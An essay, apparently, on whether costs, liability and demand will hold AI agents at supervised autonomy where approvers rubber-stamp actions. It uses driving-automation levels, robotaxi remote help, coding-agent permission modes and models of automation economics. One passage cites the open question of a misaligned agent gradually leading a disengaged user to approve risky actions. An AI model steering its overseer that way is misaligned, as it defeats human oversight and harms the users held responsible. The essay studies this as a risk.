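# Will commercial incentives keep AI agents at supervised autonomy that feels like full autonomy?

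## The claim and its terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. Suppose a programmer tells one to move a company's billing code to a newer software library. The agent reads the files and asks to edit one of them. The programmer looks at the change and approves it. The agent asks again before running the tests and before installing a package. By late afternoon it has made fifty requests, all harmless, and the programmer, busy writing an email, approves the last one, a three-line command, without reading it.

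Requests like these are called approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, and many people seem to click through them by reflex. The programmer is formally in charge and will have to explain any damage to the billing code, but the agent in effect worked alone. The freeze claim is that commercial incentives will hold AI agents at roughly this point. Costs, liability and customer demand would keep a person formally responsible for work that the person barely checks, and companies would have little reason either to restore careful supervision or to remove the supervisor.

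### Two kinds of autonomy

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes chatbots, which mostly respond to queries, from agents, which turn a high-level goal into a plan and carry it out across digital environments. This changes the supervisor's job, because a person can check a chatbot's answer before using it, but an agent's action has already happened by the time anybody reads about it.

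Under both supervised and full autonomy, the system performs the task. Under supervised autonomy, a named human must watch it and is responsible for the result, while under full autonomy no human has to watch and the provider or operator is responsible. The provider is the company that builds or sells the system, not the user who runs it. Because the system does the same work in both cases, an observer can't tell them apart by watching it and has to ask who must supervise it and who is responsible if it fails.

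A nominal supervisor is a person who has a duty to watch but in practice stops few errors. Real oversight is supervision with a substantial, measurable chance of stopping a harmful action in time. The natural measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a check stops, though there is no agreed figure for "substantial". Passi and Singh distinguish auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time and steering. An audit that discovers a deleted database may be useful for the next job, but it comes too late to protect the current one.

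### The driving levels

Carmakers and regulators have been arguing about this vocabulary for longer than software companies have. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels. The last column follows the plain wording that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, uses to describe the human's part at each level.

| Level | SAE name | What the system does | The human's part |
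|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Gives warnings and brief emergency help | Drive and monitor |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drive and monitor |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Drive and monitor |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives, under set conditions | Be available to take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives within limited service areas | Ride |
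| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives on all roads, in all conditions | Ride |

The levels in the table name different arrangements and do not rank technical quality. SAE calls them "nominal rather than ordinal", but *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people still use them as ranks. The paper also cites a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

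SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a "role" as the part a person is meant to play under the system's design, whatever that person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This bears directly on the freeze claim, because a car whose supervisor is one in name only can be at the same level as a car whose supervisor is alert.

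The safety engineer Phil Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that Level 2 is distinguished by the manufacturer saying a human supervisor is responsible for safety. Some Level 2 systems make turns at intersections and stop at red lights, and the industry informally calls such hands-free or city driving Level 2+. An advanced Level 2 system might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi. Many US state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only to Level 3 and above, so a company can avoid them by involving a person and declaring the system Level 2. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 Loophole".

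### The three questions applied

In a Level 2 car, the software steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout, and the manufacturer holds the driver responsible. This is true even for the full-time Uber driver in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), whose own estimate is the headline's 95% figure.

A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions. The person at the wheel may read a book or watch a film but must take over when the system signals. Mercedes-Benz describes liability in Germany as a combination of driver, vehicle-holder and manufacturer liability. In 2022 the company offered to accept blame for crashes caused by a fault in its system, but only if the driver had met a duty of care, according to *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (Hope, 2022).

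A driverless taxi is harder to classify because people assist it remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote staff who do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer questions that the car sends them, and the driving software can reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, which is too few for constant monitoring. How much the cars rely on them is unclear. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies his staff questioned refused to disclose how often remote helpers step in. It also cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on a helper's wrong information. California's regulators hold the company responsible. In November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered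 Waymo off the freeways, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported. A new state rule also penalises robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

With a coding agent, the answer depends on a setting. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software asks for permission before it edits files or runs commands that could change the system, and Anthropic makes the user responsible for reviewing what it proposes. In auto mode, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. It still recommends that people review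 high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it did not offer to take responsibility for actions the classifier allows. The driving scale has no level for this combination, in which nobody has to watch each action, as in a robotaxi, but responsibility has not visibly shifted away from the user, as in a Level 2 car.

Some users adjust how closely they supervise accordingly. Kai, a developer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed, but goes back to reviewing item by item when the agent comments on other teams' code.

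### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, also presents a scale made for agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and sets out five roles for the user. Its running example is an agent that helps produce a research report.

An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, for instance to summarise an article. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any part at any time. A consultant gives preferences and expert knowledge when the agent asks, while the agent plans and executes. The agent contacts an approver only when it hits an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency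 off-switch.

The programmer with fifty requests is an approver, but an approver who always says yes is, for most purposes, an observer. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver role, and elsewhere gives a reason to take it seriously. One agent might be able to earn money entirely on its own, while another needs a simple approval from a user first. A safety framework might rate the first as more dangerous, but the risks are similar in practice.

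The essay distinguishes autonomy from both agency and capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody attending to it. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. How much autonomy to grant is therefore a design decision that companies make. The freeze claim depends on this, because commercial incentives could not hold autonomy at one level if it simply rose with capability.

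### The five premises

The freeze claim rests on five premises.

1. While AI is fallible, a person who can step in adds more than they cost. An agent that has done an hour of good work and is stuck at a login page is worth little until somebody types a password, which takes seconds. Economists would call the two complements: more of one input raises the value of adding the other.

2. Thin checking is cheaper than careful checking, and cheaper than the reliability needed to do without a supervisor. Careful checking has a verification cost, the human time and money it takes to find out whether work is right. Engineering away the last rare failures costs money as well. Clicking "approve" costs almost nothing.

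3. Responsibility moves to the provider only when the supervisor goes. The point at which it moves is the liability threshold, and a provider that stops just short of it can sell most of the automation while the user keeps the risk. Carmakers say as much about Level 2, but Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that they are probably wrong and that product liability law already offers a path to shared responsibility. The policy group interface proposes that liability for AI agents shift towards developers by degrees as autonomy rises. Under a sliding scale of that sort there would be no sharp edge to stay behind.

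4. Buyers pay for relief from the work and little extra for relief from the responsibility. A customer who has already got the afternoon back may not care much whose name is on the result, at least until something breaks.

5. No rival product, technical advance or rule upsets this. It's the broadest premise and probably the easiest to attack, since a single large competitor willing to pay for its agent's mistakes could be enough.

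The claim can fail in opposite directions. If agents became so reliable that a person's help was no longer worth the wait, they would move to full autonomy. Supervisors could also provide real oversight again if careful checking became easy, for example because a tool showed them the two lines that matter.

### What people fear, and for how long

The fear is that real oversight will decay while the supervisor remains formally responsible. In Koopman's hypothetical example, a driver whose car stops at only half the stop signs will keep a foot near the brake. If the car has instead stopped correctly 999 times in a row, the driver will have lost practice and won't be ready when it runs the thousandth sign. The law may blame that driver anyway. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, uses "liability sponge" for a human operator whose position is to absorb the consequences of a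 system's failure.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the further open question of whether a misaligned agent, one whose objective runs contrary to its user's, might gradually lead a disengaged user to approve risky actions. The paper also suggests that a developer could make a formal safety argument for using an agent in a high-stakes setting on the ground that it will consult its user before acting. This argument becomes weaker as the user becomes less attentive.

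How bad a freeze would be depends on how long it lasts. "Freeze" can mean a lasting equilibrium, in which no company or buyer gains by moving away from supervised autonomy even as the systems improve, or a stage of some years, which ends once error rates, prices or laws have changed enough. The evidence from cars so far fits both meanings. A decade ago auto executives predicted that autonomous cars would be everywhere by now, but in February 2026 almost all assisted-driving systems on the market were still Level 2, according to Carrier Management (2026). S&P Global Mobility (2026) expects Level 2+ to be the mainstream path until 2030 and Level 3 to remain a niche, partly because Level 3 carries more legal exposure. But it also expects cheaper sensors and better development tools to make later Level 3 programmes more viable, which suggests a stage.

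Agents may move past supervised autonomy sooner. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the new setting as a research preview in March 2026, when the default was still a prompt for every file write and shell command. Five months later, the setting became the default on several plans. Evidence that supervised autonomy persists for a few years would support only the weaker reading. The stronger reading would require supervision to continue after the system no longer needs it.

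## Why a human stays valuable while AI is imperfect

The freeze claim's first premise is that as long as AI makes mistakes, a person who can step in adds more value than they cost. Economists studied the general version of this question long before AI agents existed. They asked how a worker's value depends on how good everyone else on the job is.

### Complements and weak links

Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other. Suppose an agent writes software from a person's instructions, and the value of the result is the quality of the instructions multiplied by the quality of the coding, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

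- If the agent's quality is 0.5, improving the instructions from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the value from 0.40 to 0.45, a gain of 0.05.
- If the agent's quality is 0.9, the same improvement raises the value from 0.72 to 0.81, a gain of 0.09.

A better agent makes the person's effort worth more because the quality of the person's work multiplies the quality of the agent's. If the two added up instead, the person's effort would bring the same gain with a better agent as with a worse one.

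Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day. In the model a product takes n tasks, and expected output is

E(y) = kᵃ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

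k is capital, the exponent a sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after a worker does that task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Firms can't make up for low-quality work by assigning more workers to the task, such as by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

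Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences in the chance of finishing a long job without a mistake. If errors are independent, as Kremer assumes, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete fifty steps without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 95% of the time. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic for AI agents, because their mistakes may come in clusters. One misread instruction can spoil twenty steps of one job and not affect the next.

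Kremer also looks at production in stages, where a late mistake destroys all the earlier work, so the best workers end up at the last stages. In Kremer's example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the rest was acceptable. This is a problem for the freeze claim, because a person who approves an agent's finished work is at the last stage. If a bad approval can ruin the whole job, a firm should want its most careful worker there, not a programmer who is busy with an email.

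### What happens to the freed time

Kremer gives each task to a different worker, whereas Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give all the tasks to one worker with a fixed amount of time and let a firm automate some of them. Imas works through the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The quality of a task done by hand is a × the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity, so doubling the time doubles the quality. A machine does a task at a fixed quality θ, for a fixed cost r.

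With n tasks and h hours, the worker spends h/n hours on each, and output is (ah/n)ⁿ. If the firm automates k tasks, the worker has h/(n−k) hours for each remaining task, and output becomes θᵏ × (ah/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The first factor is the machines' contribution. The second grows because the worker can concentrate on fewer tasks, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who, freed from routine triage, can spend more time on difficult diagnoses.

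In this model, automating one task changes the return from automating the next. A firm may therefore automate nothing for years and then automate several tasks at once, even though the machines have been improving steadily.

An example with Gans and Goldfarb's functional form and made-up numbers shows both effects. A job's output is the product of the quality of its three tasks, and a person's quality at a task equals the share of their time they spend on it. A person working alone spends a third of their time on each task and produces 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.037. If machines of quality q do two of the tasks, the person does the third full-time at quality 1, and output is q². If machines do all three, output is q³. Keeping the person therefore adds q² − q³, or q²(1−q), to output.

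| Machine quality q | Output with one human, q² | Output with no human, q³ | Value of the last human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.67 | 0.444 | 0.296 | 0.148 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.010 |

The last human adds the most when the machines are fairly good but still get a lot wrong. The human's contribution, q²(1−q), peaks at q = 2/3, where its derivative, 2q − 3q², is zero. At that point the person adds 4/27, four times what they could produce alone. Two machines raise output once their quality passes about 0.19, which is below the 0.33 the person managed on each task when working alone.

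The lumpiness shows up when q is 0.5 and each machine costs 0.1. With one machine, the person splits their time between two tasks, and output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. After paying for the machine, the firm has 0.025, less than the 0.037 it had before. With two machines, it has 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. A firm that tried only one machine would be worse off and might reasonably decide that the technology wasn't ready.

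### When the last human stops paying

So better AI first raises the value of the last human and later removes it. How long the firm keeps that person depends on what they cost. If they cost 0.05 more than a third machine, the firm keeps them until q reaches about 0.94.

The human's value also depends on the stakes. At q = 0.99, the last human is worth about 1% of the value of a perfect job, or 49 cents on a $50 task and $9,800 on a million-dollar contract. The same agent might therefore work alone in one trade and with a well-paid human partner in another. Premise 1 would then fail in some trades before others, starting with cheap and repetitive work.

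The example generously assumes that a person with enough time makes no mistakes. If the person's quality is only p, their value is q²(p−q), which reaches zero when the machine is as good as the person. A person with p = 0.9 adds no value in this job once q is 0.9, although the machine still fails one time in ten. The premise should therefore be that AI is worse than the available person at whatever remains to be done, which is a much stricter condition than AI being fallible.

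Like *O-Ring Automation*, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds thresholds, with part of the benefit of improving AI arriving only once quality passes a certain point. Imas adds a reason why a worker's value might end abruptly. Suppose that automating one task takes a $10 million investment. If the worker has nineteen other tasks, the firm still has to pay the worker afterwards, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. A reader who commented on Imas's essay concluded that the value of workers in such jobs will keep rising and then suddenly disappear.

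By this reasoning, a nominal supervisor's job is vulnerable because its one remaining task is approving requests, and firms have most reason to automate single-task jobs. Anthropic's auto mode has already removed most of that task while leaving the user responsible.

There is some evidence that partial automation often makes sense on cost alone. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) calibrates a model to computer-vision work and finds that most tasks worth automating at all are best automated in part, with people doing the least predictable share. But when many customers share the cost of a system, as they do when a provider sells AI as a service, the best choice shifts towards better models and more automation. Providers sell agents this way, so the best level of automation is probably higher for agents than it was for a factory that had to pay for its own vision system.

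The labour economist David Autor draws the contrast for a whole economy in his lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he asks whether anybody would miss us if we did not go to work. While some tasks still need people, labour multiplies what computing power produces, and the value of an extra worker grows as fast as output. If machines can do every task, labour only adds to the total, and a worker is worth the computing power they save, which stays constant however rich the economy becomes.

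### Who earns the income

The three-task example concerns one firm. Working out who gets paid when every firm can use the same AI requires a model of the whole market, which *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) provides.

Each person in the model has knowledge z between 0 and 1, and each problem has a difficulty drawn at random from the same range. People solve the problems whose difficulty is below their knowledge, so someone with z = 0.8 solves 80% of them. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt problems, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help workers when they get stuck. Each request takes a share h of a solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer, so one solver can support 1/(h(1−z)) workers with knowledge z. If h is 0.5, a solver can support four workers with z = 0.5 or twenty with z = 0.9.

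In the model, AI turns computing power into many identical agents, all with knowledge z_AI. An autonomous agent can do everything a person with the same knowledge can, so it can attempt problems alone or help others. A non-autonomous agent can only give advice.

A human solver who supervises autonomous agents earns (z − z_AI)/(h(1 − z_AI)). For somebody who can solve every problem, z is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/h, however good the agents are. Better agents need help less often, but the solver can supervise more of them. In the three-task example, the human's value fell as the machines approached perfection because the number of jobs was fixed, whereas Ide and Talamàs assume that agents never run out of problems to work on. Waymo's remote staff work in a similar way, since each car needs little help but the fleet is large enough to keep somebody employed. If AI becomes perfect (z_AI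 = 1), this income disappears and even the most knowledgeable people lose from AI.

In the model, who gains also depends on what the agents may do. If autonomous agents are about as knowledgeable as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply their expertise to a large, cheap workforce. The least knowledgeable tend to lose because the agents compete with them and the best solvers switch to supervising machines. If AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable gain the most, but total output is lower because some computing power goes unused.

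A supervised agent does the work, unlike an adviser, but may need a person's consent, so it fits neither case exactly. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) uses a broader definition that covers it. AI is autonomous if it can solve a problem without any human act, and non-autonomous if each unit of output needs some human input, which may be judgment, accountability or a physical act. An agent that writes an entire program but must wait for a signature is non-autonomous by this definition.

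Garicano extends the model to a world where computing power may exceed the supply of problems worth giving to AI, and the outcome depends on what is scarce.

| Conditions | Who earns the income | What happens to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power is scarce | Owners of computing power, and people whose knowledge saves it or adds to it | Everybody has work |
| Computing power is abundant and AI is autonomous | Mostly the owners of the problems, for instance a firm that controls access to customers | People who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and the rest handle exceptions |
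| Computing power is abundant and AI is non-autonomous | Workers, who receive all of it | Everybody has work, and wages move closer together |

The AI's autonomy, rather than its ability, decides who gets the income. Suppose z_AI is 0.9 and computing power is abundant. If the AI is autonomous, the price of computing power falls to zero, the owner of each problem earns 0.9, and everybody with knowledge below 0.9 is unemployed. If the same AI needs a human act for every problem, human time becomes the bottleneck, and all the income goes to the people who supply it. Ability still decides how many people know more than the AI, and so how many keep their jobs in the autonomous case.

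Abundant autonomous AI need not cause mass unemployment. If firms can create new problems for AI at a cost C below z_AI, they will keep doing so until computing power is scarce again and its price settles at z_AI − C. With z_AI at 0.9 and C at 0.3, the price is 0.6, and people are worth paying because they save computing power. Garicano describes C as a packaging cost, the cost of specifying the job, supplying the right data, verifying the result and making it safe to pay for. Liability can therefore keep a person in each job and also limit how many jobs there are for AI to attempt.

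Garicano's results also imply that the owner of a problem has a motive to end supervised autonomy. When AI must have a human, the owner earns nothing and labour earns everything. If the human were not required, the owner could use the same AI and earn z_AI on each problem. The more a required signature is worth to the people who can sign, the more someone else could gain by abolishing it. In such a market, the freeze would last only if something stronger than the buyer's own interest, such as a law, kept the requirement in place.

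These models assume perfect competition with no profits, which is a poor description of the market for frontier AI. In his slides, Autor calls the Ide–Talamàs model "Formally elegant, profoundly reductive / impoverished, relevance unclear". That is harsh, but the model does have only one kind of knowledge and one kind of AI, while the people who supervise agents have to know about customers, office politics and which server must never go down. The models are more useful for finding out what a human's income depends on than for predicting its size.

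### Radiology

Radiology has been the usual test case since 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to do the job better in five to ten years, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, and that period has now passed. Some models had beaten radiologists on benchmarks by 2017.

The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% over a decade, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, who says there is "a huge shortage" in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). US training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to figures Gans takes from the writer Deena Mousa. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and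 2034, compared with an average of 3% across all occupations, CNN reports.

Pay has also risen. Mousa puts average income in 2025 at $520,000, over 48% higher than in 2015, though some of that increase is presumably inflation. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at $571,000. Hinton has since said his prediction was only about image analysis, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

Meanwhile hospitals have bought a great deal of AI. Imas counts more than 870 radiology tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. In November 2026 Rad AI projected that its reporting products would reach 20% of the US market, or more than 80 million exams a year (Imaging Technology News, *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market*, 2026). This is a vendor's forecast for software that helps with reports, not a forecast that AI will read a fifth of the country's scans.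 A market report by MedScout found that hospitals short of radiologists are buying AI to add capacity, not to replace the people who read images, and that reimbursement determines which imaging tools become widely used (Imaging Technology News, *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*, 2026).

Hinton's forecast was wrong about jobs, and the figures are what we would expect if premise 1 is true. They are weaker evidence for the focus mechanism than they look, because an ageing population needs more scans, and if demand grows faster than the supply of trained doctors, pay will rise whether or not AI makes each doctor more productive. Some tools may even make radiologists less productive. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can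 slow radiologists down, because they have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real. Such a tool would increase demand for radiologists by wasting their time. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing pay and output at similar hospitals that use more and less AI, which can't be done with national totals.

Garicano treats radiology as a case of non-autonomous AI, in which real-world variation and liability keep a person in each job, so the income goes to labour. Radiologists also provide much of their value outside reading images, by communicating with patients and other doctors and taking responsibility for patients' care. If that is right, radiologists owe part of their position to rules that don't apply to programmers. A hospital can't simply let an unlicensed system sign its reports, while in most industries a company may run code that no human has read.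 Radiologists have remained valuable for a decade after AI first beat them on benchmarks, but coding agents could lose their human supervisors much sooner.

The work left to humans may also be divided between people. Gans imagines a hospital where AI has begun to read images and managers have to reassign the remaining tasks. They might create a broad clinical role that combines consulting with other doctors and monitoring the model, or they might give the consulting to a senior clinician and the monitoring to a specialist. Under the second plan, the specialist's main job would be supervision, with enough time to do it properly. This is compatible with the freeze claim.

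### A signature earns income too

The main objection to using these models here is that they explain why a firm keeps a human, but not whether the human supervises well. Garicano's non-autonomous case requires a human input, and accountability meets that requirement as well as judgment does. If a law required a licensed person's signature on every piece of AI work and the signers read nothing, human time would still be the bottleneck and the signers would still collect the income. The model also doesn't cover who bears the loss when a signed document turns out to be wrong, which is a question for liability law.

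In O-ring models, a careless worker lowers everybody's output. These models fit supervision poorly because the human in them performs one of the tasks, whereas a supervisor checks a task that the agent has already performed. If an agent gets a job right with probability q, and the supervisor catches and repairs a share c of the failures, the success rate is q + c(1−q). The supervisor therefore adds c(1−q), which falls as q rises over its whole range. The cross derivative of the success rate with respect to q and c is −1, so careful checking and a reliable agent are substitutes in the formal sense.

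Premise 1 therefore mixes two kinds of help. A person who supplies something the agent lacks, such as a password or knowledge of what the customer really wanted, becomes more valuable as the rest of the work improves. But a person who looks for the agent's mistakes becomes less valuable per job as mistakes become rarer. More jobs can make up for this, since ten times as much work at the same error rate contains ten times as many errors. However, offsetting a large improvement in reliability takes a large increase in volume, and the supervisor must then read far more to find each error.

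A human who tries to help also doesn't always improve on the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who neglect correlation, treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. A person who combined the two sources perfectly would always add something, but above a certain level of ability, the AI does better alone than with a person who neglects correlation. If human and AI information overlap heavily, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the human, and the pair never beats both the human alone and the AI alone.

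The value of careful supervision to an employer depends on how much more it saves than nominal supervision. Suppose an agent gets 99% of jobs right, a careful supervisor catches 80% of its failures, and a nominal one catches 10%. Careful supervision then saves an additional 0.7% of the value of the average job. On a $50 task, that is 35 cents, which pays for only a few seconds of a skilled programmer's attention.

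## Why checks become fewer as agents improve

Premise 2 is that thin checking costs less than careful checking, and less than the reliability needed to do without a supervisor. The 35 cents that careful supervision saves on a $50 task supports the first comparison, but that calculation used a fixed number of checks. A firm also decides how often to check, and the cheapest arrangement has fewer checks as the agent improves.

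### One check for a whole chain

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI does it and a person verifies the output, and automated if AI does it and passes the result straight to the next AI step. An AI chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist reads the report but doesn't check the data or the analysis separately.

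The expected human time for a chain of k steps is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

Here t is the time it takes to prompt the AI and verify the last step, and each q is the chance that the AI gets a step right. If the result fails the check, the AI repeats the whole chain and the person checks again. An extra step lowers the chance of success but adds no check, so the checking time per attempt doesn't depend on the length of the chain.

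Suppose a job has three steps, each check takes ten minutes, and the agent gets each step right with probability q and redoes any work that fails a check. Checking every step takes an expected 30/q minutes, and checking once at the end takes an expected 10/q³ minutes.

| Success rate per step | Check every step | Check once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 57.7% | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
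| 80% | 37.5 minutes | 19.5 minutes |
| 95% | 31.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| 99% | 30.3 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

With a bad agent, a single check at the end takes more time than frequent checks because the person keeps discovering only then that something went wrong at the start. Above a success rate of about 58%, the single check takes less time, and at 95% it takes little more than a third as long as frequent checks.

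In a longer job, the firm can also put a few checks along the way. If all steps are equally reliable and all checks cost the same, the formula shows that total cost is lowest with a check every −1/ln(q) steps. This means a check about every ten steps at a success rate of 90%, every twenty at 95% and every hundred at 99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore removes about nine checks in ten. For the programmer with fifty approval prompts, an agent that is right 99% of the time would justify one check, at the end.

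Chains can even include steps that a person does better. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs 25, 6 and 8 units of time for three steps, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 units in total. Giving all three to AI and checking only the last takes 15.6 units, even though about three attempts in four will fail. The person avoids 25 units of work on the first step, and the AI's weakness at the second step adds only some retries.

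The order of the steps also affects how much AI a firm uses. The paper describes a job with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI, but if the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check covers both and AI does half the job.

In the longer run, a firm can also redesign the supervisor's job. In the chaining model, whoever checks a chain needs only enough skill to verify its last step, so the firm may hire somebody cheaper. This conflicts with Kremer's argument that the best workers belong at the last stage because a late mistake destroys the most work. The conclusions differ because the person at the end never makes a mistake in the chaining model.

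### When the final check misses faults

A chain in the model runs until it succeeds, so the final check must find every fault. A supervisor who could do that would still provide real oversight, just less often. The model also assumes that a failure only means another attempt, which is reasonable for a draft report but not for a payment that has already left the account.

Suppose instead that the final check catches only a share c of faulty results. If the whole chain is right with probability P, an attempt passes the check with probability P + (1−P)(1−c), where the second term is the probability that the attempt is faulty and passes anyway. In the three-step job at 95% per step, P is about 86%. A checker who catches half the faulty results spends 10.8 minutes on the average job, compared with 11.7 for the perfect checker, but 7.7% of the accepted work is faulty. The worse checker is faster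 because missed faults cause no retries, and would look more productive to a manager who measured only time.

Checking every step adds little if each check catches 80% of faults wherever it is placed. Faulty work then makes up 3.1% of what passes with a check at every step and 3.2% with a single check at the end, a difference that hardly justifies twenty more minutes. Frequent checks are useful if faults are easier to see in small pieces, as they often are. For example, a reader of the finished report may have no way of knowing that the data left out a whole region. If step-by-step checks catch 80% of faults and a single check at the end catches half, the shares are 3.1% and 7.7%.

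*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* notes that checks could take longer for longer chains, and that chaining would still save time if the increase were small. But if the final check needed thirty minutes to be as good as three separate ones, checking only at the end would take 35 minutes, more than the 31.6 for checking every step. Most of the time saved in the original example comes from not checking the intermediate steps. Whether that is harmless depends on how much of those steps is visible in the final result.

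### Three tests of the chaining model

The paper tests its predictions on two sets of data. One is O*NET, the standard US database of occupations, which divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Human raters had judged which tasks AI could speed up, and Anthropic's records of conversations with its Claude models show which tasks people used AI for. O*NET doesn't give the order of the tasks, so the researchers had a language model order them.

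The other is a catalogue of business processes, with 13,482 steps in 525 groups, in which practitioners recorded the order of the steps themselves. It doesn't label which steps are done with AI, so the researchers matched each step to the most similar O*NET task. After matching, only 4% of steps were marked as done with AI, compared with 13% in O*NET.

The first prediction is that AI steps come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings. However, an average of 1.45 means that most runs were a single step.

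The second is that a step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbours do. The researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. In the simplest comparison, AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did a neighbouring one. The difference was 4 to 6 points after controls for the type of occupation or work. Steps two places away made no detectable difference after those controls. The business-process data had too few similar steps for this test.

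The third is that AI does less of a job if the steps that suit it are scattered. In the business processes, when scattering was one standard deviation higher, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O*NET, the estimates had the right sign but were too small to distinguish from zero. The February 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* reported this effect for occupations, but the October version no longer finds it there.

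These are associations, as the paper says. A bigger problem for premise 2 is that nobody observed a check. The tests count a step as done by AI whether or not a person verified it, so they can show that AI work clusters but not that people check only the end of a cluster. AI work may cluster simply because someone who has a chatbot open for one task keeps using it for the next. The case for fewer checks still rests mostly on the arithmetic.

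### Cheap to do, expensive to verify

The chaining model holds the length of a check constant while the agent improves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask what happens when doing the work becomes cheap much faster than verifying it. They give each task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

w × t / S

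where w is the wage of the person checking, t is how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. Experience helps because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting. Experts also charge more, so if one works twice as fast for three times the wage, each check costs 50% more.

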